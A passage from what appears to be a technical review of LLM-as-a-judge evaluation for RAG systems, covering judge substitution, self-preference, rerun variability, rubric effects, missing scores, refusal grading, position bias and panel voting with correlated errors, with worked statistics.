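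| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | −0.13 | The two main feature effects survive |
| GPT-4 to Llama 3.3 70B | −0.05 to −0.11 | The same system leads, by a different margin |
| GPT-5.1 to Sonnet 4.5, inside RAGAS | −0.02 | Only two configurations tested |

On graded answers, the level is the least consistent of the three across judges. A reported 0.80 could plausibly have been 0.60 with another current judge. Both pairs of Claude judges show that using a newer model from the same company doesn't prevent such shifts.

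Changing the judge can change a ranking if it shifts some systems' scores more than others. On Dell's long queries, switching to the Llama judge lowered gpt-oss's scores by 0.10 and Llama's own by 0.05. That difference was smaller than gpt-oss's original lead of about 0.10, so gpt-oss stayed ahead by a smaller margin. In Mohammadi's pilot, the difference between the shifts was slightly larger than the lead, so the ranking reversed. Scores from a single judge can't show how large this difference is, even with a narrow confidence interval, because the interval only reflects how scores from that judge would vary with other questions.

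Two evaluators can have similar average scores or highly correlated scores and still differ on individual verdicts. Opus 4.7 and RAGAS had similar averages but often differed on which answers passed. Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.84 but quite different averages.

### Severity or self-preference

Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers in Mohammadi's pilot, so it may have favoured them. With the plain prompt, switching the judge to Sonnet raised the rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers, but only from 0.26 to 0.41 for Llama's. If Haiku had been equally lenient with both models' answers, one might expect both rates to rise by about the same amount.

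A stricter judge can raise the two models' rates by different amounts without favouring either, because the models may make different mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 covered parts, Haiku's answers contain 25 obvious additions and 31 subtle ones, while Llama's contain 26 obvious and 15 subtle. A judge that detects only the obvious additions would report 0.25 for Haiku and 0.26 for Llama, while one that detects them all would report 0.56 and 0.41, which are the observed rates. Mohammadi concludes that most of the gap looks like general leniency, but that the two explanations can't be separated with these data. A shared preference for Claude's style could also affect Sonnet's scores.

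Ranking answers removes some of the ambiguity. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, they calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. Every judge has to assign each rank from first to eighth, so a judge's strictness doesn't affect the result. The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

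The same comparison would be harder to interpret using scores. Suppose the other judges give every answer a 4, while a strict judge gives its own answer a 3.8 and every other answer a 3. The strict judge clearly favours its own answer, yet scores it 0.2 lower than the other judges do.

Even a rank bias doesn't show why a model favors its own answers. The model may make the same factual error when it answers and when it judges. For example, it may write that an unsafe treatment is safe and then accept that claim as a judge. The judges in this experiment had no reference answer to check against. A reference should reduce such errors in RAG scoring, but judges can still apply different standards for a good answer.

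The evidence from RAG systems on whether judges favor their own answers is mixed. At Dell, the Llama judge scored its own answers to long queries 0.05 lower than GPT-4 did, and gpt-oss's answers 0.10 lower. On short queries the pattern reversed, and it scored its own answers 0.11 lower and gpt-oss's 0.07 lower. GPT-4 and gpt-oss are both OpenAI models, so a family preference in GPT-4 could also have affected these differences, but it would not by itself explain the reversal.

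Levy and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers from the same retrieved documents that GPT-5.1 used. As the RAGAS judge, GPT-5.1 gave Sonnet's answers higher average faithfulness in all four configurations, by 0.03 to 0.18. Any preference GPT-5.1 had for its own answers was too weak to put them ahead, but it could still have reduced Sonnet's lead.

Outside RAG, *ProactBench* (2026) reports a result that looks more like family preference. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 points under Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 under Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 ranked first under all three judges, but most of its lead under GPT-5.4 depended on the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 may have scored GPT-5.5 higher because the two models are related, or because it gave more weight to something GPT-5.5 does well.

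Using a panel of judges from different companies limits the effect of a judge's preference for its own company's answers, but doesn't measure that preference. In test runs before their main experiment, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the GPT judge's vote decided the result in favour of an OpenAI product in only 1 of 544 gradings. Removing that judge left the ranking unchanged. But with three judges, one vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, which they rarely did on these questions. The GPT judge could have favoured OpenAI's answers more often and been outvoted.

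## The same judge with a different rubric, a second run or missing scores

A score can also change when the judge model stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same 500 pairs of answers under eight sets of instructions, and repeated each set without changes. Repeating the default set moved the total score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. One altered set lowered the total by 4.09 points.

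The judge in that experiment chose the better of two answers to general coding and mathematics prompts, rather than scoring RAG answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a task closer to RAG scoring, in which ten reasoning models decided whether answers to 600 questions were correct, given a reference answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the wording of the instructions hardly affected that figure.

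### Running the same judge twice

Yorke's prompts come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and the stored answers come from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and each time chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being significantly better to the second being significantly better. Yorke converted the verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two numbers for each pair. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss and zero is a tie. The total score puts the overall average on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models performed equally well.

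Three runs with the default instructions gave totals of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the total barely moved. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of prompts switched between a win and a loss.

Yorke had fixed the exact model version and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The judge's results still varied, although many evaluators assume that these two precautions make a judge repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) suspects that cloud servers cause the remaining variation, though the experiment doesn't test this. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change how tiny rounding errors add up. When two words are almost equally likely,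 such an error could change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the judge's reasoning may then differ.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on stored answers. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of them, but in the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

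Yorke's 21.2% is much higher, partly because of the study's design. The two models were almost level, so many prompts were close, and each outcome combines two verdicts that can both vary. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other also counts as a win, but that rule explains little of the figure, since counting such cases as ties lowers it only to 19.3%.

For a RAG evaluation with pass or fail verdicts, it is easy to estimate how far a rerun will move the average. If two runs disagree on a share f of n answers, and each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

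√(f / n)

With 5% disagreement, a rerun would typically move the score by about 2.2 percentage points for 100 answers and about 0.7 points for 1,000.

Whether this variation changes a ranking depends on the judge and how close the systems are. Gemini picked the same top five of ten models in every run, while Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three identical runs, because several neighbouring models had nearly the same score. Rerunning the judge can't resolve all such near-ties, because a different set of prompts could also reverse them. Ayyagari estimates that even with a perfectly repeatable judge, five to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on Arena-Hard would be too small to distinguish from chance.

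### Changing the instructions

Yorke's eight sets of instructions combine three choices: which criteria the judge applies, whether it reasons before giving a verdict, and whether the prompt describes the task as coding assistance. These are the results of changing one at a time:

| Instructions | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
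| Default | | | 21.2% |
| Describe the task as coding | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

Some outcomes would have changed without any new instructions, so Yorke subtracts the average of the two rerun rates. For the accuracy-first criteria, that leaves 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points. Under these criteria, the judge had to rate a correct answer above a more helpful but less correct one. This change of priorities altered individual outcomes in both directions but barely changed the total.

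The coding description made a smaller difference, 3.8 points after the subtraction. Most of that difference came from the mathematics prompts, for which the description was false.

Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, 28.2 points after the subtraction. Most of the affected prompts became ties, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter instructions also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

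These shorter instructions also gave much more repeatable verdicts, but a judge can be repeatable without being accurate, for example by calling every pair a tie. Yorke had no human labels to check which instructions produced better verdicts.

A few prompts had answers that Yorke could check. In one, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed all three. In an earlier run, the judge gave the failing program a decisive win under the default instructions but preferred the working one under the accuracy-first criteria. When the default instructions were run again three months later, the judge also preferred the working program. This is only one case, but it shows that a judge without a reference answer can give different verdicts on a question of fact.

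### Why clear-cut verdicts are more stable

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges that had a reference answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Across the 60 combinations of ten judge models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, the judges' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Changing the prompt length altered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and reducing the reasoning effort altered it by 0.1.

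The accuracy figures are somewhat flattering because the judges helped set the standard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on it, and they resolved only the other 47 questions by hand. A mistake shared by that many combinations would therefore have counted as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 questions, so none could be marked wrong on those. An accuracy of 96.5% means 21 errors in 600 questions, all among the remaining 171, so the average error rate was about 12% on questions where the judges disagreed at all.

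The mix of errors also changed with the prompt, even though accuracy was similar. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Out of 21 errors, that is roughly 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections with the shortest prompt, compared with 11 and 10 with the longest. The shortest prompt would overstate the system's score by about 2.2 percentage points (13 of 600), and the longest by about 0.2.

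Besides adding detail, the long prompt required the judge to reject any answer with a missing part and to check that the reasoning behind a correct result was sound. An answer whose final value matches the reference but whose derivation is faulty could pass under the short prompt and fail under the long one.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't run any combination twice, so we can't tell how many of the changed verdicts were run-to-run variation. Changing the prompt length switched 2.5% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning effort switched 2.0% even though it had no significant effect. The shift towards stricter verdicts is harder to attribute to chance because nine of the ten models showed it.

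A simple calculation helps explain why these judges looked so much steadier than Yorke's. Suppose a judge passes a certain answer with probability p each time it reads it. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a judge marks an answer correct with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 2% when p is 0.99, 18% when p is 0.90 and 50% when p is 0.50. If the reference is "1986" and the answer is "1987", p is close to 0 and almost every run will agree. If an answer gets four facts right and one wrong, p depends on how the judge applies the rubric and may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

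In both experiments, verdicts changed more often on close or ambiguous cases. Repeating Yorke's default instructions changed the outcome 43.4% of the time for prompts that another run had scored as exact ties, compared with about 5% for prompts with the widest margins. Switching between Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judge models changed 4.1% of verdicts overall but 36.5% on the 47 ambiguous questions. A RAG test with short factual answers will probably resemble Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, while one with long, partly correct answers will probably be closer to Yorke's. The judges also differed. Yorke's judge, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly used newer reasoning models.

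A scale from 1 to 5 has four boundaries that an answer can fall near, while a pass or fail verdict has only one. Crossing a boundary on the longer scale changes the score by less, however, so the average grade can stay steady even when many individual grades change.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how positive or how toxic a sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all designs, the average rating differed from the average human rating by only 0.11 points. The typical error for a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for positivity and 0.61 for toxicity, but ratings that were too high and too low partly cancelled out in the average.

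One choice of scale shifted even the averages, by up to 0.93 points with nothing else changed. Some prompts asked for toxicity from −3 to 3, and the judges tended to rate sentences too high, probably because 0 looks like the natural grade for a harmless sentence. On the scale from 1 to 7, 0 becomes 4, which means moderately toxic. The same could happen in RAG scoring wherever judges read a meaning into a grade that the conversion formula ignores.

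### A faithfulness rating without the sources

The prompts in both earlier experiments described what the judge had to decide, but the prompt in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos, 2026) named its criteria without defining them. The paper compared six search strategies for a RAG system that answers questions from about 464,000 scientific papers. The judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, faithfulness, relevance and clarity, and gave an overall grade. It saw only the question and the answer, not the retrieved papers.

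A judge can't check whether a paper supports an answer without seeing the paper. It can still compare the answer with facts from its training, look for contradictions and flag details that sound invented, so its score rates how plausible the answer seems. In the museum example, the reply "1987" is fully faithful to the travel page that gives that year. Without the page, a judge that could recall the correct year would mark the reply down, while one that couldn't might give it full marks, and neither score would measure whether the page supports the reply.

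The published averages suggest that the judge made little distinction between faithfulness and accuracy. These are the results for questions about the problem that a paper addresses:

| Search strategy | Accuracy | "Faithfulness" | Right paper among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT, which matches texts word by word | 3.93 | 4.71 | 92.8% |
| Rewritten question, results reordered by a model | 3.77 | 4.56 | 47.5% |
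| Plain search | 3.64 | 4.41 | 46.3% |
| Rewritten question | 3.61 | 4.39 | 39.7% |
| Three searches merged | 3.55 | 4.32 | 38.6% |
| Model decides whether to search | 3.49 | 4.28 | 45.7% |

In every row, faithfulness is between 0.77 and 0.79 points higher than accuracy. For the other half of the questions, which ask about a paper's methods, the gap is between 0.63 and 0.66. The faithfulness rating therefore adds almost nothing to the accuracy rating when comparing the strategies. Real faithfulness and accuracy might also rise together when the search improves, but this judge could not have detected a case in which they didn't.

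The problem is clearest with the last strategy. For 30 questions, the model skipped the search and answered from memory. The judge accepted these replies as genuine answers and then had to rate their faithfulness, even though the model had retrieved no papers to check them against.

Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge couldn't check the evidence. Their main finding, that ColBERT was the best search strategy, doesn't depend on the faithfulness rating, because they knew which paper each question came from and could count how often each strategy found that paper.

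A usable definition can be short. When Levy and colleagues asked people to rate faithfulness, they defined 1 as the supplied text supporting every factual claim and 0 as it supporting none, and told the raters not to use outside knowledge. The evaluator also has to decide what else the judge sees. *MARO* (2026), which tests a RAG system for Korean policy reports, found that identical answers got different scores depending on which record of the system's intermediate steps the judge received.

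### Answers without a score

Sometimes an evaluation produces no score for an answer. RAGAS faithfulness, for example, is undefined if the judge model finds no claims in the answer, because the formula would then divide by zero. A score can also go missing when a program can't find the verdict in the judge's reply.

In one of Ayyagari's pilot runs, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable. The judge had to explain its choice before stating it, and sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which cut off the verdict. Ayyagari's tight limit on the model's internal reasoning probably made this more common. Requiring a fixed data format with a separate field for the verdict raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8%.

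Suppose 35 of 100 answers have no score and the other 65 average 0.90. Leaving out the missing scores gives an average of 0.90. Counting them as zero gives 65 × 0.90 / 100, or 0.585. If all 35 had earned full marks, the average would be 0.935.

More generally, if a share m of the scores is missing and the rest average s, the true average lies between

(1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m

The range is as wide as the missing share, here 0.35. Reporting 0.90 assumes that the 35 missing answers are as good on average as the scored ones, while reporting 0.585 assumes that they all deserve a 0. The second assumption is hard to justify if the scores are missing only because the judge's replies were cut off.

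The answers without scores may well differ from the rest. Refusals and very short replies are the most likely to contain no claims, so leaving them out can remove one kind of behaviour from the average. Unreadable verdicts may be more random, and Ayyagari didn't find them concentrated in any identifiable group of prompts.

*AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation library, treats unreadable verdicts as errors. Yorke instead never fills in a missing verdict and removes the prompt from every comparison that needs it, so that both sets of instructions are compared on the same prompts. This removed very few prompts, because only 4 of 17,000 verdicts were missing. If 35% were missing from one system and a different 35% from another, the questions with verdicts for both could be a small and unusual subset.

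Averages over different sets of answers can be misleading. In *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of assistants for company data, Gemini without any documents scored 1.00 for faithfulness on 20 responses that made nothing up. The full assistant, also using Gemini, scored 0.90 on all 100 questions. *Orbit AI* warns against comparing the two figures, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that removing the documents made the system more faithful. In *MARO*, changing which answers were scored reversed a comparison between an ordinary RAG system and two simplified versions of the new system.

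### How rubrics grade "I don't know"

A refusal is a decision by the RAG system, not a failure of the evaluation, but some rubrics turn it into a missing score or a zero. This is how several of them treat the reply "I don't know":

| Rubric or metric | If the answer is in the documents | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Orange's human grades, 1 to 5 | 3 | Correct behaviour |
| Mohammadi's verdicts | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |
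| Rathi and colleagues' ratings | 0 | 0 |
| TruLens groundedness, basic version | Grounded | Grounded |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0, or no score if the judge model finds no claim | The same |

Rathi and colleagues' judge first decides whether the reply is a genuine attempt to answer. If it isn't, every rating is 0, while the worst real answer gets 1, so a refusal scores lower than a completely wrong answer. Yet the system had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient. Under the strategy that let the model decide whether to search, 440 of the 467 refusals came after a search whose results the model considered inadequate. That strategy missed the right paper for more than half of the questions, so many of those refusals were probably justified.

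The published averages leave out the zeros, but Rathi and colleagues also report averages that include them. Including the zeros lowers the same strategy's overall grade from 3.54 to 3.46. The order of the six strategies stays the same, but every strategy answered at least 96.9% of the questions, so including the zeros was unlikely to change the order.

The rule matters more when systems differ in how often they refuse. Suppose a cautious system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 20, while a bolder one answers 75 correctly and gets 25 wrong:

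| Treatment of refusals | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Earn half marks | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Left out | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The bold system scores higher only if a refusal counts as a wrong answer. That rule may suit a quiz, but a bank's customers would probably prefer 10 false statements and 20 refusals to 25 false statements.

Rewarding refusals can also make scores misleading if the test includes questions that the documents can't answer. On a small diagnostic set in *Orbit AI*, Gemini without documents scored 0 on the 16 answerable questions and full marks on the 4 unanswerable ones, for a total of 0.20. A system that refused every question could get the same score. The full assistant scored 0.275, of which 0.20 came from the four unanswerable questions.

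## Whether a judge validated on one dataset can be trusted on another

Few teams grade enough answers by hand to test a judge model, so many choose one that agreed well with people on a public dataset. That agreement is a poor guide to how the judge will do on other datasets. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three datasets, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and twentieth on another. Automatic scores can still rank RAG systems much as people do, but mainly when the systems differ clearly and each score is an average over many questions.

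### The same 21 judges on three datasets

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. Each time, the judge saw two answers to the same prompt and had to choose the better one. What counts as better depends on the dataset:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, in which human experts chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness instead of preference.
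- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one good answer and one that the dataset's makers rejected.

These are the kappas between judge and human labels for six of the judges, with ranks in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
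| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |
| Range of all 21 | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Llama dropped 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14, which doesn't match its own table of ranks.)

The ranks exaggerate the change, because the judges' scores are so close together on MT-Bench. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.03, and 13 of the other 20 judges are within 0.03 of Llama, so its fifth place means little. The scores are better evidence. Llama was 0.05 below the best judge on MT-Bench and 0.59 below the best on JudgeBench, a difference far too large to be chance.

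Judge rankings transfer better between some benchmarks than others in Norman and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the rankings don't transfer. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, so a judge's rank on JudgeBench was a good guide to its rank on RewardBench. The correlation is only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of the others, probably because MT-Bench measures taste more than correctness.

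These models also ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or tightly limited, which made the judges easier to compare. This probably lowered some scores on JudgeBench, where a judge may have to solve a problem before it can tell which answer is right.

### Raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. They attribute this gap to agreement by chance, which explains only part of it.

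Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa should be

(0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

Chance correction alone would lower 0.849 to 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69. For that, the judge and the humans would each have to choose the same position, such as the first answer, about 81% of the time.

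The two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie. Kappa includes those comparisons and treats "tie" as one of three labels, so a judge that picks a winner where the humans saw none loses kappa but no raw agreement. If the three labels are about equally common, chance agreement is 1/3, and a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of

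1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 = 0.67

Including the ties therefore lowers agreement from 0.849 to about 0.67, and correcting for chance lowers it further, to 0.511. Each step accounts for roughly half of the gap.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, supports this reading. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. RewardBench is also a useful check because its labels have no ties. Llama's raw agreement there was 0.892, which should give a kappa of about 0.78, close to the reported 0.769.

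Norman and colleagues make a related error in their discussion. They give a kappa near 0.48 for a chance agreement of 1/3 and a raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85, but the formula gives 0.70 to 0.78. Kappa is still more informative than raw agreement, and someone who reads "85% agreement" should ask how ties were handled. But it would be wrong to conclude that 34 to 41 points of a judge's agreement are due to chance.

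The 2023 paper also suggests why MT-Bench separates judges so poorly. Two human experts agreed with each other on 63% to 67% of comparisons, ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. The 21 judges average a kappa of 0.44, so a typical judge agreed with the humans almost as well as the humans agreed with one another. Labels this noisy leave little room for a better judge to score higher.

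### Repeatable judges that favour one position

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of them on MT-Bench, with a test–retest score of 0.992 out of 1. It was also the most biased towards one position. They measure this as

position bias = | share of wins for the first answer − 0.5 |

Because every pair appears in both orders, a neutral judge would have a position bias of 0. Qwen scored 0.192, so it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined a high test–retest score (0.988) with position bias, though its bias was smaller, at 0.125. A high test–retest score therefore doesn't rule out position bias.

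A low position bias score can also be misleading. Minimax M2.7 scored only 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs when the order within each pair was reversed. The score was low because the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some of them were probably ordinary run-to-run variation, since Minimax was the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench.

A judge's sensitivity to answer order also varies between datasets. On average, swapping the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B the share rose from 8% to 25%, while for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4% to 2%. A judge that passes an order test on easy questions may therefore fail it on hard ones. In RAG scoring the judge often grades one answer at a time, so there are no answers to swap, but the order in which it reads the answer and the reference could still matter.

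### Larger and newer judges

A team that doubts its judge may replace it with a larger or newer model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how much this helps. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They also included GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison.

The judges worked on four datasets. LLMBar has pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge, while PandaLM and Chatbot Arena have more ordinary pairs. The fourth is a set of 200 answers to technical support questions from Judge's Verdict, the RAG study by Han and colleagues. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

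| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

Yang and colleagues tested each step from one model to the next on the three datasets of pairs, 18 tests in all. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 0.022 on these datasets.

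These tests can miss real gains. Qwen3 improved by another 6 points on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but the gain came in two steps, each too small to detect with 419 examples. It is safer to conclude that an upgrade's benefit depends on the dataset. On the RAG answers, the largest Qwen3 model scored 6.5 points below the smallest, although with 200 answers the intervals overlap.

Even a much stronger judge's accuracy depends on the dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench, while five small open-weight models averaged 66%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, the averages were 71% and 65%, so the stronger judges' lead fell from 26 points to 6. The strong judges may be worse at this task, or the labels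 may be more debatable, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to collect several verdicts and take the majority. This helps only to the extent that the verdicts' errors differ. Yang and colleagues had the same judge vote up to five times on each example, with enough randomness to vary its answers. They measured the correlation between the errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means every vote repeats the same error.

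On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Their model of voting turns such a correlation into an expected accuracy. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, it gives these results:

| Votes | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.706 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the judge gets most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so extra votes fix only the few questions in between. The model fits the real panels well, with a typical error of 0.008 on LLMBar and 0.004 on PandaLM, compared with 0.078 and 0.093 for a calculation that assumed independent errors.

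The example Yang and colleagues give in the text is less convincing. Qwen3 1.7B reached an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Because this judge is wrong more often than right, independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.445 with three and 0.431 with five. The small gain therefore doesn't show that correlated errors prevented a larger one.

Panels of different models also fell short of what independent errors would give. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on a task close to the entailment checks in RAG metrics. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

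effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On a dataset called MNLI, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many similar judges someone adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% (Qwen3 32B) |
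| SNLI, the same task on other texts | 77.7% | 84.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli concludes that the panel doesn't meaningfully beat its best member. But without human labels, you can't know which member is best, and Qwen3 32B, the best on MNLI, was not the best on SNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge, though running nine judges is expensive.

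On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 9% of those. Some of these verdicts may be defensible readings rather than errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

Strong judges from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test on RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, about one point above the three judges' average accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote was right on 68%, three points below their average. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its equivalent number of independent votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised accuracy only from 90.0% to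 91.5%.

### Judges that compare RAG answers with a reference

None of these tests closely resembles scoring factual correctness, where the judge has a reference answer. Han and colleagues tested that kind of scoring on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, which range from reading comprehension and technical support to PDFs and corporate documents. Four models wrote the answers with no documents, with retrieved passages or with the passages known to be relevant. Three trained people graded each answer, and 54 judges scored it with the RAGAS Answer Accuracy metric.

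A judge had to pass two tests. Its scores first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade, which 36 judges achieved. Han and colleagues then compared the judge's average kappa with the three people to the kappas among the people themselves, which averaged 0.801:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge is labeled "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Of the 54 judges, 27 passed, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. The term "super-consistent" is misleading because the test measures agreement with people, not whether a judge repeats its own verdicts.

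The pass mark is more lenient than the formula implies. Qwen3 30B had a kappa of 0.780 and a z of −0.04. With a human average of 0.801, that would require a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is implausible for three kappas near 0.8. Han and colleagues recalculate the human average for each judge after adding it to the group, which seems to lower the pass mark. Judges passed with a kappa of about 0.75 or more, and only five reached the human average. The number that pass also depends on the limit chosen for z. If z must be at least −0.5, 18 judges pass, and if it must be at least −1.96, 33 do.

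Eight of the judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study, which makes it possible to compare their kappas:

| Judge | Judge's Verdict, with a reference | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.786 | 0.283 |
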